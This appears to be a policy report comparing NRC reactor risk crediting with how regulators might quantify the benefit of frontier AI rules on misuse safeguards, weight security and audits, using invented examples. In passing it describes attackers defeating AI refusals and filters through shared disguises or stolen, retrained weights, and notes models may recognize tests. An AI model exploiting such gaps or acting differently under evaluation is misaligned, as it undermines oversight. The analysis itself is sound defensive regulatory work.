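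Their objection to the 50-mile limit is sound. For the largest Mark I reactor release in the 2015 study, extending the count to 100 miles raised the collective dose from 3.1 to 6.9 million person-rem and the offsite cost from $47 billion to $88 billion. A large pool fire could spread cesium even farther. The NRC responds that it tested the wider area, and in the Pennsylvania study this did not change the result unless other assumptions were also favorable.

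The objection about cleanup is only partly right. The staff modeled decontamination as lasting one year, but they also allowed for land to stay off limits for up to 30 years while radiation declined, and they treated land that was still unsafe after that as lost.

A 2016 National Academies report, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security of U.S. Nuclear Plants: Phase 2*, called for a risk assessment that covered both accidents and sabotage, and both pools and dry casks. The NRC has no estimate of attack frequency to use in such an assessment. Including casks could also weaken the case for moving fuel into them, because the 2013 study ignored the risks of loading and storing casks. The staff's decision to give no explicit credit to the emergency equipment that plants acquired after Fukushima also favored moving fuel.

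A simple calculation shows how much the frequency matters. Suppose a pool fire would do $500 billion of harm, an invented figure, and thinning the pool would prevent nearly all of it. Without discounting, spending $50 million would be worthwhile if such a fire would otherwise occur about 5 times per million reactor-years, which is the top of the NRC's range for releases of any size. At the bottom of the range, the same spending would return about 15 cents on the dollar. The case for thinning the pools depends on whether sabotage or an omitted accident would put the frequency of large fires near or above the top of that range. Neither side can show that with the existing data.

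### Emergency equipment without a risk credit

The NRC relied instead on the adequate-protection exception to require portable pumps, generators and other emergency equipment. On March 12, 2012, it ordered every plant to prepare to keep the core, the containment and the spent fuel pool cool after an extreme natural event. A second order that day required instruments to monitor the water level in spent fuel pools.

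The equipment became part of the base case for later proposals, including the filters analyzed in 2015, so those proposals had less risk left to remove.

In 2019 the NRC wrote the two orders into its general regulations. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Addenda* (2018) treats the cost of complying with the orders as already spent and counts only the additional cost of the rule. It puts that cost at $7.2 million, or about $110,000 for each of 65 sites to spend roughly 1,250 hours checking the rule against existing programs and making limited updates. The staff ran 10,000 simulations to estimate the uncertainty in that cost, and most of the uncertainty came from how long the checking would take.

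The staff put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. The rule would preserve the safety gains from the orders, and its main additional benefit was regulatory efficiency, since the NRC would no longer need separate orders or license conditions for new plants. The staff concluded that the rule was justified and was not a backfit. This accounting is consistent, since owners already had the equipment, but it also means that neither the orders nor the rule required the staff to estimate how much the equipment lowers the frequency of accidents.

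The Commission had meanwhile removed several requirements from the draft rule, including those on staffing, communications, drills and protection against reassessed earthquake and flood hazards. The staff's summary still listed adequate staffing and communications among the rule's benefits, although the Commission had left both to guidance. The analysis did not include a risk estimate for each requirement, so it doesn't show how much safety, if any, was lost by removing them.

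## What a frontier AI risk model would need to credit a rule

The NRC required portable emergency equipment without estimating how much it would reduce the frequency of accidents, but its staff had most of what they needed to make the estimate. They had models of the plants, records of how often pumps and generators fail, and a program for calculating the harm from a radioactive release. A regulator would need a counterpart to each of these to estimate how much a frontier AI rule reduces risk.

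The argument behind a risk credit has seven premises. If they all hold, an analyst can subtract the adjusted case from the base case and attribute the difference to the rule.

| Premise | What reactor analysts use | Nearest counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful end state has a clear definition | Core damage, large early release | A catastrophe above a stated number of deaths or dollars |
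| Exposure has a comparable unit | Reactor-year | A serious attempt at an attack, or a year in which one developer holds one model |
| The list of paths to harm is reasonably complete | Event trees and fault trees | Attack scenarios, with no agreed list for most kinds of harm |
| Safeguards have measured failure rates, including shared failures | Records of tests and real emergencies | Tests of refusals and filters, mostly against simulated attackers |
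| The rule has a known effect on those rates | Usually engineering judgment | Before-and-after tests for some safeguards, judgment for the rest |
| Analysts can forecast what would happen without the rule | Existing requirements and voluntary measures | The same, plus every model the rule does not cover |
| Analysts can estimate the harm per event | Simulated releases, using weather and population data | Scenarios whose costs range over several orders of magnitude |

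Reactor analysts do not satisfy every premise either. They seldom have data on how well a proposed rule will work, and they have no estimate of how often deliberate attacks occur. Both gaps are central for frontier AI because many of the rules under discussion are meant to stop attackers.

Three possible rules illustrate the difficulties. The first would require developers to stop their models from helping people carry out attacks. The second would require them to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. The third would require outside audits.

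### Defining the harm and the exposure

Legislators have begun to define the end state. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to the deaths of more than 50 people or to damage above $1 billion. Analysts could count events with that definition, but it puts a cyberattack that does just over $1 billion in damage in the same class as a pandemic. Core damage is a similarly broad category, so reactor analysts go on to sort releases by size and timing.

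The word "contribute" is harder to define. Core damage is a physical condition of one plant, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot contributed to an attack if the attackers used it mainly to translate documents. Analysts who only want to credit a rule can avoid that argument by counting every attack above the threshold, with or without AI, and estimating how many fewer there would be under the rule.

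The reactor-year is a useful unit because the number of American reactors changes slowly and one year of operation is much like the next. "Model-years" would not be comparable, since one model may have a few hundred users and another hundreds of millions. For a misuse rule, a better unit is a serious attempt at an attack, which corresponds to the initiating event in a reactor model. For a rule on theft, the unit could be a year in which one developer holds one valuable model. For an audit rule, it could be a model release.

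To compare the three rules, analysts would have to convert each result into expected catastrophes per calendar year. That requires a count of releases, which developers can supply, and a count of serious attempts, which nobody has. Attempts that fail early may never be noticed.

### Listing the paths to harm

PRA depends on analysts being able to identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts cannot do this for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Any practical model will cover only a small part of the possible scenarios, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. Analysts are best placed in cybersecurity, where they can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. No equivalent exists for chemical and biological attacks or for loss of human control over an AI system.

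Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers cannot easily divide a neural network into parts as they can a power system. For a power system, they can look up how often generators, transformers and breakers each fail, and combine the rates. An AI system might also fail in ways its designers never considered, much like a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

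This objection is strongest for loss of control, where the AI system's own behavior starts the accident. It is weaker for misuse, because attackers still have to acquire materials or break into a network, avoid detection and carry out the attack. Analysts can study those steps without understanding how the model works internally, and they treat AI help as a change in the chance of success at each step.

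A risk model that gives a lower bound on total risk can still overestimate a rule's credit. If a chatbot refuses attackers and they switch to a method that the risk model leaves out, the estimate will omit the risk from that method and give the refusal rule too much credit.

### A rule on misuse safeguards

All the numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make ten serious attempts at a catastrophic attack each year. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 if they get substantial help from an AI system and 0.0002 if they don't. Without the rule, they get that help in 20 percent of attempts. The rule requires better refusals, filters and account checks, which lower the share to 5 percent.

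Without the rule: 10 × (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.0002) = 0.0036 events a year

With the rule: 10 × (0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.0002) = 0.0024 events a year

The credit is 0.0012 events a year, or about one catastrophe prevented every 830 years. In general:

Credit = N × (h₀ − h₁) × (s₁ − s₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, h₀ is the chance that an attempt gets AI help without the rule, and h₁ is the chance with the rule. An attempt succeeds with probability s₁ if it gets AI help and s₀ if it doesn't. Even a rule that prevented all AI help would leave 0.002 events a year, because some attempts would succeed without AI help.

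The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Events per year without the rule | Events per year with the rule | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0036 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| Half of the attackers newly refused get the same help from a model outside the rule | 0.0036 | 0.0030 | 0.0006 |
| Developers would have cut the chance of getting help to 10 percent anyway | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
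| AI help raises the chance of success only to 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.00215 | 0.00045 |
| The rule also deters one attempt in ten | 0.0036 | 0.00216 | 0.00144 |
| Newer models raise the chance of success with help to 0.002 | 0.0056 | 0.0029 | 0.0027 |

The outside model in the second row might be one anyone can download or one from a developer in another country. If every refused attacker could use it, the rule would get no credit.

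The formula would also let a regulator compare rules without a complete risk model. If one misuse rule lowers an attacker's chance of getting help from 20 to 5 percent and another lowers it from 20 to 10 percent, the first gets 1.5 times the credit of the second, whatever the number of attempts or the value of the help. Tests of the safeguards would be enough to rank the two rules, as long as both affect the same attackers and drive equal shares of them elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues suggest that different risk models can produce the same ranking of several measures even when their estimates of the damage differ. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the better rule is worth its cost.

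Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data do not support precise probabilities. Such bands are sensible for deciding which risks deserve attention, but they are too coarse for crediting most rules. The rule in the example cuts the risk by a third, from 0.0036 to 0.0024, but both values lie between 0.001 and 0.01, so an analyst who reported only the band would show no improvement.

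### What tests can measure

The chance that attackers get help is the easiest of these quantities to test. If a filter blocks every request in about 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested. A developer can run that many trials automatically, while a plant owner would need decades to start one generator 3,000 times. But real attackers may send kinds of requests that the developer didn't test.

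Analysts also need to know whether a test measures the chance of getting help on one request or over a whole attempt. Suppose the 20 percent and 5 percent in the example are chances per request. If each attacker makes four independent requests, the chances of getting help at least once are 59 percent and 19 percent, and the credit rises to 0.0032. If each attacker makes 100, nearly every attacker gets help at least once under either policy, and the credit falls to about 0.00005. In practice the requests would not be independent, since a developer may close an account after several refusals and an attacker may learn from each one.

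The effect of AI help on an attack's chance of success is much harder to measure. Even if researchers could run the whole attack as an experiment, with 1,000 teams using AI and 1,000 without it, they would expect one success in the first group and 0.2 in the second, which is too few to measure the difference reliably. They therefore have to divide the attack into steps and test harmless substitutes for some of them.

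Small errors can then multiply across the steps of an attack. If AI help makes success 38 percent more likely at each of five steps, the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed, as in the example. If the improvement at each step is only 20 percent, the attack becomes about 2.5 times as likely to succeed, and the credit falls from 0.0012 to 0.00045.

Analysts cannot count on overestimates at some steps to offset underestimates at others. Jackson and colleagues expect capabilities to rise together, so a system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Yet in most current models, analysts treat the inputs as independent. Modeling the links between inputs takes a lot of evidence, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

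### Attackers adapt, and developers replace their models

Attackers who meet a stronger safeguard may turn to a weaker one or give up, whereas a pump does not fail more often because an engineer has protected the pump next to it. The cut-set calculation can account for attackers' responses only if someone supplies new values for them.

Shared failures are also different for AI because attackers can cause them deliberately. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten and their misses are unrelated, one request in 100 gets past both. If half of each filter's misses come from the same way of disguising a request, about one in 20 gets past both. Once attackers learn of that disguise, they can use it every time, and most of their requests may get through. In the earlier reactor example, contaminated fuel could stop both generators, but the chance of contamination did not depend on who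 knew about the shared tank.

Frequent model replacement creates a separate problem. A generator may stay in service for decades, and engineers can pool its record with those of similar machines. If a developer replaces its model every six months, each version in the example will face about five serious attempts, far too few to estimate its safeguards' failure rate from real attacks. The old version's record also may not apply to the new one.

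A yearly credit for an AI rule therefore needs to state the date it applies to. In the last row of the table, better models more than double the credit because refusing to help prevents more harm. If downloadable models then catch up, most of the credit disappears. The NRC can multiply one year's benefit by a plant's remaining life, adjusted for discounting, but doing that for an AI rule would mean assuming that attackers and models stay the same for twenty years.

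At the workshop, participants generally wanted analysts to update risk models after substantive changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on a fixed schedule. They also doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. A more detailed risk model could represent attackers and defenders responding to each other, but it would need many more inputs, most of them supported by little evidence.

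### Securing model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and can often train it to stop refusing. Theft therefore bypasses protections that may otherwise work well, like a pipe break that carries radioactive material past the containment.

Suppose also that in any year there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals a model's weights and spreads them. If that happened, attackers would get help 60 percent of the time, and the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.0068 a year. A security rule lowers the chance of theft to 4 percent. The table shows the rule's effect over one year, again with invented numbers.

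| Rules in force | Expected events per year | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00392 | 0 |
| Security rule only | 0.00373 | 0.00019 |
| Misuse rule only | 0.00284 | 0.00108 |
| Both | 0.00258 | 0.00134 |

The credit for the two rules together is slightly more than the sum of their separate credits. In the reactor example of better backup power and faster recovery, the combined credit was less than the sum because each measure left less risk for the other to remove. Here, theft bypasses the safeguards that the misuse rule strengthens, so the security rule removes more risk when the misuse rule is also in force. An agency that evaluated the security rule alone would underestimate its risk reduction by more than a quarter.

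The largest unknown is how often capable groups will try to steal weights. Developers can hire experts to attack their systems and learn how likely an attempt is to succeed, but these exercises, like the mock attacks at nuclear plants, do not measure how often anyone would try. Past thefts are a poor guide because a model becomes a more attractive target as its abilities grow, and because developers may not notice a careful theft.

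A security rule's credit also depends on how long the loss from a theft would last. A stolen model can't be recalled once copies have spread, whereas a broken generator can be repaired. If the stolen model stayed useful for three years, the rule's credit for preventing one year's thefts would be roughly three times what it would be if the model stayed useful for one. If free models matched it after a few months, the credit would be much smaller.

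### Requiring outside audits

An audit prevents harm only if it causes someone to act differently. The auditor has to find a serious flaw that the developer would not have found anyway, and the developer has to fix it before attackers use it. To use invented numbers, if an audit finds 60 percent of serious flaws, the developer fixes 80 percent of those in time, and the developer would otherwise have missed half of those, the audit removes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24 percent, of serious flaws.

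If attackers get help only through such flaws, and fixing a flaw stops everyone who would have used it, the chance of getting help falls from 20 to 15.2 percent. The audit rule's credit is then just under 0.0004 events a year, a third of the misuse rule's credit. These assumptions favor the audit rule, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. Fixing 24 percent of the flaws may therefore stop far fewer than 24 percent of attackers.

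A regulator could collect some of the evidence by giving auditors models with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find. It could also record how quickly developers fix what auditors report. Estimating what developers would have found on their own is harder, unless the regulator can compare similar developers with and without audits.

The auditor's independence affects these numbers. Auditors who use the developer's own tests will tend to miss the same flaws the developer does, which is another kind of shared failure. Workshop participants warned against letting one organization both provide services to a developer and audit it. An auditor who depends on a developer for other work may also be reluctant to report a serious problem.

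NRC analysts usually assume in their base case that plant owners already follow existing requirements. Under that assumption, many audit rules would get no credit, because they only improve compliance. If an AI regulator adopted the same convention, it would give no credit to an audit that checked whether developers followed the misuse rule. To credit the audit, the regulator would have to estimate how often developers break the rules, and it could not then assume full compliance when estimating the misuse rule's benefit.

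### The baseline without the rule

Many AI studies estimate uplift, which is how much using an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They compare people who have AI help with people who do not. Crediting a rule instead requires comparing what would happen with the rule to what would happen without it. A rule on an AI model that provides a great deal of uplift will still earn little credit if attackers can easily switch to another model.

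A rule also earns less credit if the attackers it turns away switch to a weaker model. Suppose they all use one that raises their chance of success to 0.0006, halfway between no help and full help. The credit is again 0.0006, the same as if half of them had found an equally good model.

Analysts also need to know what developers would do voluntarily. In the third row of the first results table, developers would have lowered the chance of getting help from 20 to 10 percent without a rule. That is two-thirds of the improvement the rule requires, so the rule's credit falls by two-thirds. A developer might instead weaken its safeguards if competitors attracted customers by refusing fewer requests. In that case, using today's safeguards as the baseline would overstate safety without the rule and give the rule too little credit.

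The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that fewer attacks will happen without help from frontier models, and that it will often be unclear which attacks had no such help. Common records of software vulnerabilities typically omit whether AI played a part. Researchers may have to rely on experiments in which some volunteers work without AI, but people used to AI may do worse without it than people who never had it.

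For reactors, accident records and near-miss reports provide at least a weak check on the finished risk calculation. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues find that potential precursors are poorly documented. Researchers can still check individual parts of a risk model against experiments, much as NRC staff compare a predicted rate of grid power loss with plant records.

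### Break-even analysis

When an agency cannot estimate a rule's risk credit, it can calculate how large the credit would have to be. If a rule costs $500 million a year and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would do $1 trillion of harm, it breaks even by cutting the yearly probability by:

$500 million / $1 trillion = 0.0005

That is one catastrophe prevented every 2,000 years. If the misuse rule cost this much, it would pass easily, because its credit of 0.0012 would be worth $1.2 billion a year. It would still pass if half of the newly refused attackers found another model, but not if more than about 58 percent did. It would fail if developers would have made two-thirds of the improvement anyway, or if AI help raised the chance of success only to 0.0005.

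The calculation can settle some disputes. If everyone agrees that the yearly probability of a $1 trillion harm is below 0.0005 without the rule, a rule that costs $500 million can't be worthwhile, even if it eliminates the risk. If they instead accept the example's base case of 0.0036, the rule has to remove about 14 percent of the risk to justify its cost. Officials can then argue about whether better safeguards could achieve that, which is a narrower question than how dangerous AI is.

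But the answer depends on the assumed harm, and analysts have little evidence about that either.

| Assumed harm per event | Cut in yearly probability needed to justify $500 million a year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 |
| $10 billion | 0.05 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0005 |
| $100 trillion | 0.000005 |

If a catastrophe caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's law, a rule that costs $500 million a year would have to prevent one every two years to justify its cost. If the damage were $100 trillion, preventing one every 200,000 years would be enough. Supporters could therefore justify almost any rule, even a very weak one, by assuming a large enough disaster, so an agency should show the result for several levels of harm and give its reasons for each.

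Averaging the harm can hide the same problem. If 90 percent of catastrophes would do $10 billion of harm and 10 percent would do $10 trillion, the average is about $1 trillion, and almost all of it comes from the larger catastrophes. A rule that mainly stopped amateurs might prevent many of the smaller attacks and few of the larger ones. Its average benefit per attack prevented would then be much closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

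Break-even analysis also cannot show that a rule will achieve the necessary reduction, or that it is better than a cheaper one. If the harm were $1 trillion, a $50 million rule that cut the probability by 0.0004 would have a net benefit of $350 million a year, while a $500 million rule that just broke even would have no net benefit.

### Break-even analysis under Circular A-4

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the cost-benefit guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules. The Department of Transportation's staff guide, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, puts the usual threshold for a full analysis at an annual economic effect of $100 million. A federal AI rule that cost $500 million a year would be well above that threshold.

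OMB issued the circular in 2003 and replaced it in 2023. In an order on deregulation, the White House (2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the earlier one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 2003 version is now in force.

The 2003 circular recommends break-even (or "threshold") analysis when an agency cannot quantify benefits or costs that are likely to be important. The agency should also explain which unquantified effects matter most and why. An AI regulator could therefore present the 0.0005 calculation as a recognized form of analysis. The circular sets no standard for how plausible the required reduction must be, so the regulator would still have to defend its judgment that the reduction is plausible enough.

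Under the circular, agencies should also carry out a formal quantitative analysis of the main uncertainties when a rule's annual economic effects reach $1 billion, using probability distributions where they can. The misuse rule's estimated benefit of $1.2 billion would meet that threshold, though its cost would not. The agency would then need distributions for the number of attempts, the value of AI help and the share of attackers who switch models. For now, most of these would come from expert opinion.

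An agency could also decline to put a dollar figure on a rule's benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of certain air pollution rules, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency argued that the dollar figures had implied more certainty than was warranted, but said it would keep estimating the reduction in emissions. An AI regulator could likewise report only that a rule cut attackers' chance of getting help from 20 to 5 percent. That would avoid a speculative estimate of harm, but officials would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth $500 million a year, and they would know less about the assumptions behind that decision.

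## What current AI risk models and data can supply

Researchers have published estimates of most of the quantities needed to credit a misuse rule with reducing the risk of cyberattacks, but only a few of those needed for biological attacks. Nearly all of these estimates rest on expert judgment. The evidence is weakest on how often attackers get help, the quantity a misuse rule would change.

### Listing the paths and linking them

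Wisakanto and colleagues offer a method for listing the ways an AI system could cause harm. Assessors review the system's capabilities, subject knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace each path forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to whatever in the system made it possible. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

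The method should uncover dangers that assessors would miss if they tested only for familiar ones, but its bands are too coarse to credit most rules. For unforeseen dangers, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin in the assessed risk. This margin can make a decision about the whole system more cautious. However, if an analyst adds the same margin to the base case and the adjusted case, it cancels out in the subtraction and does not change a rule's credit.

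At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, 22 experts discussed how to quantify such paths. One approach is to model each type of attack as a chain of steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) develops another approach that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. Analysts can include defenses as variables, so they could compare the results with and without a rule.

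Bayesian networks are difficult to use because analysts have to supply so many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also has no loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other over time.

Nobody can yet test either kind of model against actual catastrophes. Workshop participants suggested checking instead whether a model's results stay stable when its inputs change, and whether its most important inputs keep the same ranking when expert estimates change. A model can pass both checks and still omit an important kind of attack.

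### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed numbers come from the nonprofit SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that steal secrets. Each model has the same form:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

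Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, then calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given success in the one before.

They first estimated every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, mostly using data from before criminals widely used it. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baselines. They then linked the factors to scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, an expert estimated its value if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

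Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts worked on only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. It has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert gave 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a high value, a low value and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, and prompted it to answer as five invented specialists. One human expert looked through its answers for implausible values.

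In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. It rose the most for phishing by amateurs. If AI systems could solve every task in both benchmarks, the expected losses would be higher still. In some models the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly from AI raising their chance of success or the damage they did.

Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on the small-company model. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. The groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

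### Best guesses and averages

Part of the reason for such gaps is that an expected loss depends heavily on how high an expert thinks a value could go. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here m is the most likely value, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose an expert thinks 100 attackers is most likely, with a range from 50 to 1,000. The mean is about 242. If the top of the range were 300, the mean would be 125, although the most likely value is still 100. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples where the text says so.)

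Oddly, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to lower the expected loss in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that current tools would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which helps explain the result because such ranges lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented example, the narrower range alone would cut the expected number of attackers by almost half. The NRC's review of the station blackout rule had the same weakness, because its base case and later estimate came from different methods.

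A single expert can also dominate the mean. The calculation draws all its values from one expert at a time and gives each expert equal weight. If eight experts' answers implied a loss of $1 billion and the ninth's implied $50 billion, the mean would be about $6.4 billion. In the results from human experts, the mean lay above the middle half of the estimates. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value one-third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of difficulty.

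Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparing attack types and showing experts exactly where they disagree.

### The missing safeguard term

None of the nine models can yet credit a misuse rule, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. They left safeguards out because determined attackers could usually get around them, and they note that an extra factor for access would be easy to add. With that factor, a rule's credit would be:

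Credit = (a₀ − a₁) × (U − B)

B is the yearly loss without AI, U is the yearly loss if every attacker has full access, and a₀ and a₁ are the chances that an attacker gets access without and with the rule. As an invented example, suppose full access would add $20 billion a year (U − B) and the rule lowers the chance of access from 90 to 60 percent. The rule's credit would be 30 percent of $20 billion, or $6 billion a year. Estimates from human and simulated experts differ by about a factor of ten. If the added loss were ten times smaller, the credit would fall to $0.6 billion a year.

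The formula also treats all attackers alike. If the most skilled attackers are the best at getting past safeguards, the 60 percent who still succeed will account for more than 60 percent of the added loss. Murray and colleagues also hold defenses constant, although companies that suffer more attacks will probably spend more on protection. Ignoring that extra spending would make U, and therefore the credit, too high.

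The risk model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes a term that a rule could change. It multiplies the added harm from AI by an exposure factor that depends on how a developer releases its model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 if only vetted users can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. Suppose a model would add $10 billion of harm a year with public access. A rule that allowed only vetted users would be credited with reducing that harm by $6 billion a year if the factor for vetted users were 0.4, but by $2 billion if it were 0.8. These figures are invented. Anterola and colleagues' factors are also illustrative, and they say their evidence is weakest on how well release conditions work.

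The evidence is strongest on the total harm from cybercrime, but even that is uncertain. The starting estimate is about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. If AI raised total harm by 2 percent, it could add between $2 billion and $20 billion a year.

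For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold. For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving instead of estimating harm. That threshold may be a sensible warning sign, but nobody can use it to calculate averted harm without a model of what faster progress leads to.

### Asking experts for the difference

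Some researchers skip most of the causal chain and ask experts how much a risk would change. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked about human-caused epidemics, in a memo on AI-enabled biological risk. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

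| Source | Harm | Change in circumstances | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | At least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 | An AI capability to build such worms becomes widely available | Median probability roughly triples |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A human-caused epidemic, per year | AI systems reach certain capabilities | Median rises from 0.3% to 1.5% |
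| Axios | A catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | People make no effort to reduce the risk | Rises from 12% to more than 20% |

The first two rows show the effect of an AI capability rather than a rule, so they can only give an upper limit on how much risk a rule could prevent by keeping the capability away from attackers. For epidemics, that limit is 1.2 percentage points a year, or one epidemic every 83 years. If a rule prevented half of the added risk, its credit would be 0.6 points. The half is an invented figure, and the real fraction is what a regulator most needs to know.

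Even the upper limit may be too high. The experts estimated the risk in a world where AI systems have passed certain tests, and some may have factored in other ways that world might differ from today's, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or more people trying to misuse AI. A rule on AI safeguards would not remove those other differences.

The worm study shows that experts may agree about a danger without agreeing on how to reduce it. Halstead and Righetti broke the risk down into attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and used past worms as case studies. In their pilot survey of experts, the median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold if the capability became widely available. But the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. The sample was small, and Halstead and Righetti call all their estimates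 highly uncertain.

The last row comes closest to a before-and-after estimate of safeguards. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If a catastrophe did exactly $100 billion of damage, reducing its probability by 8 percentage points over five years would be worth $8 billion, or $1.6 billion a year. That would more than cover the cost of the hypothetical $500 million rule in the earlier break-even example. But "mitigation" here covers everything that developers and governments might do, so a regulator could not tell how much of the reduction belongs to one rule, especially as the credits of overlapping rules do not simply add up.

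The survey's other answers also give reason for caution. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85 percent. They surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, but the separate percentages do not show by how much.

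### How much weight elicited estimates deserve

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC as a precedent for relying on experts. The comparison is partly fair, because the NRC's adjusted cases also depend on judgment.

An NRC expert may have to estimate how much a generator would improve with better maintenance, but the model's other inputs come largely from plant records. Experts on AI attacks have to estimate nearly every factor at once, often for AI systems that do not exist yet. Two groups answering the same questions gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten, which suggests that AI estimates need a wider error factor than the NRC's minimum of five.

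An estimate of an AI rule's benefit elicited from experts therefore deserves less weight than an NRC estimate for a rule on backup power. A closer comparison is the agency's work on sabotage, where the staff often describe a rule's benefit only in words. A rough number with stated assumptions gives critics more to examine than a verbal description does.

Researchers can ask experts either about each step of an attack or directly about the total. Asking about each step makes it more likely that the experts have the same scenario in mind, and the answers show which step matters most. But precise answers about the steps will not correct a model that leaves out something important, such as attackers switching in large numbers to a method that has become profitable. An expert who estimates the total can allow for such effects, although nobody else can see how. Asking the same experts both kinds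 of question would at least show how much the two methods' estimates differ.

### What tests and trials can add

Measurements could replace some of this judgment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) describes results from cyber ranges, which are computer networks built for practicing attacks. On ranges without active defenders, frontier AI models with explicit instructions and network access have carried out multi-step attacks on their own. According to the report, they cannot yet complete an attack on a well-defended target without human help.

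Each condition of these tests corresponds to part of a causal model. The instructions stand in for an attacker's decision to attack. Network access means the first step has already succeeded, and the absence of defenders means nobody interrupts the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI model completes the range in 60 percent of runs. If a real attacker would get into the network 10 percent of the time and then escape detection 20 percent of the time, the chance of a successful attack would be 1.2 percent. The range measures only the 60 percent, and a rule on refusals or account checks would not change that figure.

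Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks useful mainly for showing that a capability exists, not for estimating how likely people are to use it or what effect that would have. Workshop participants also worried that AI models may recognize when they are being tested, and that developers report results selectively and in formats that outsiders cannot compare.

Uplift trials, in which only some of the volunteers get an AI system, come closer to what a risk model needs. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's results with the risk model's estimates before using those results as inputs to the model. Each trial would then be a partial test of the model.

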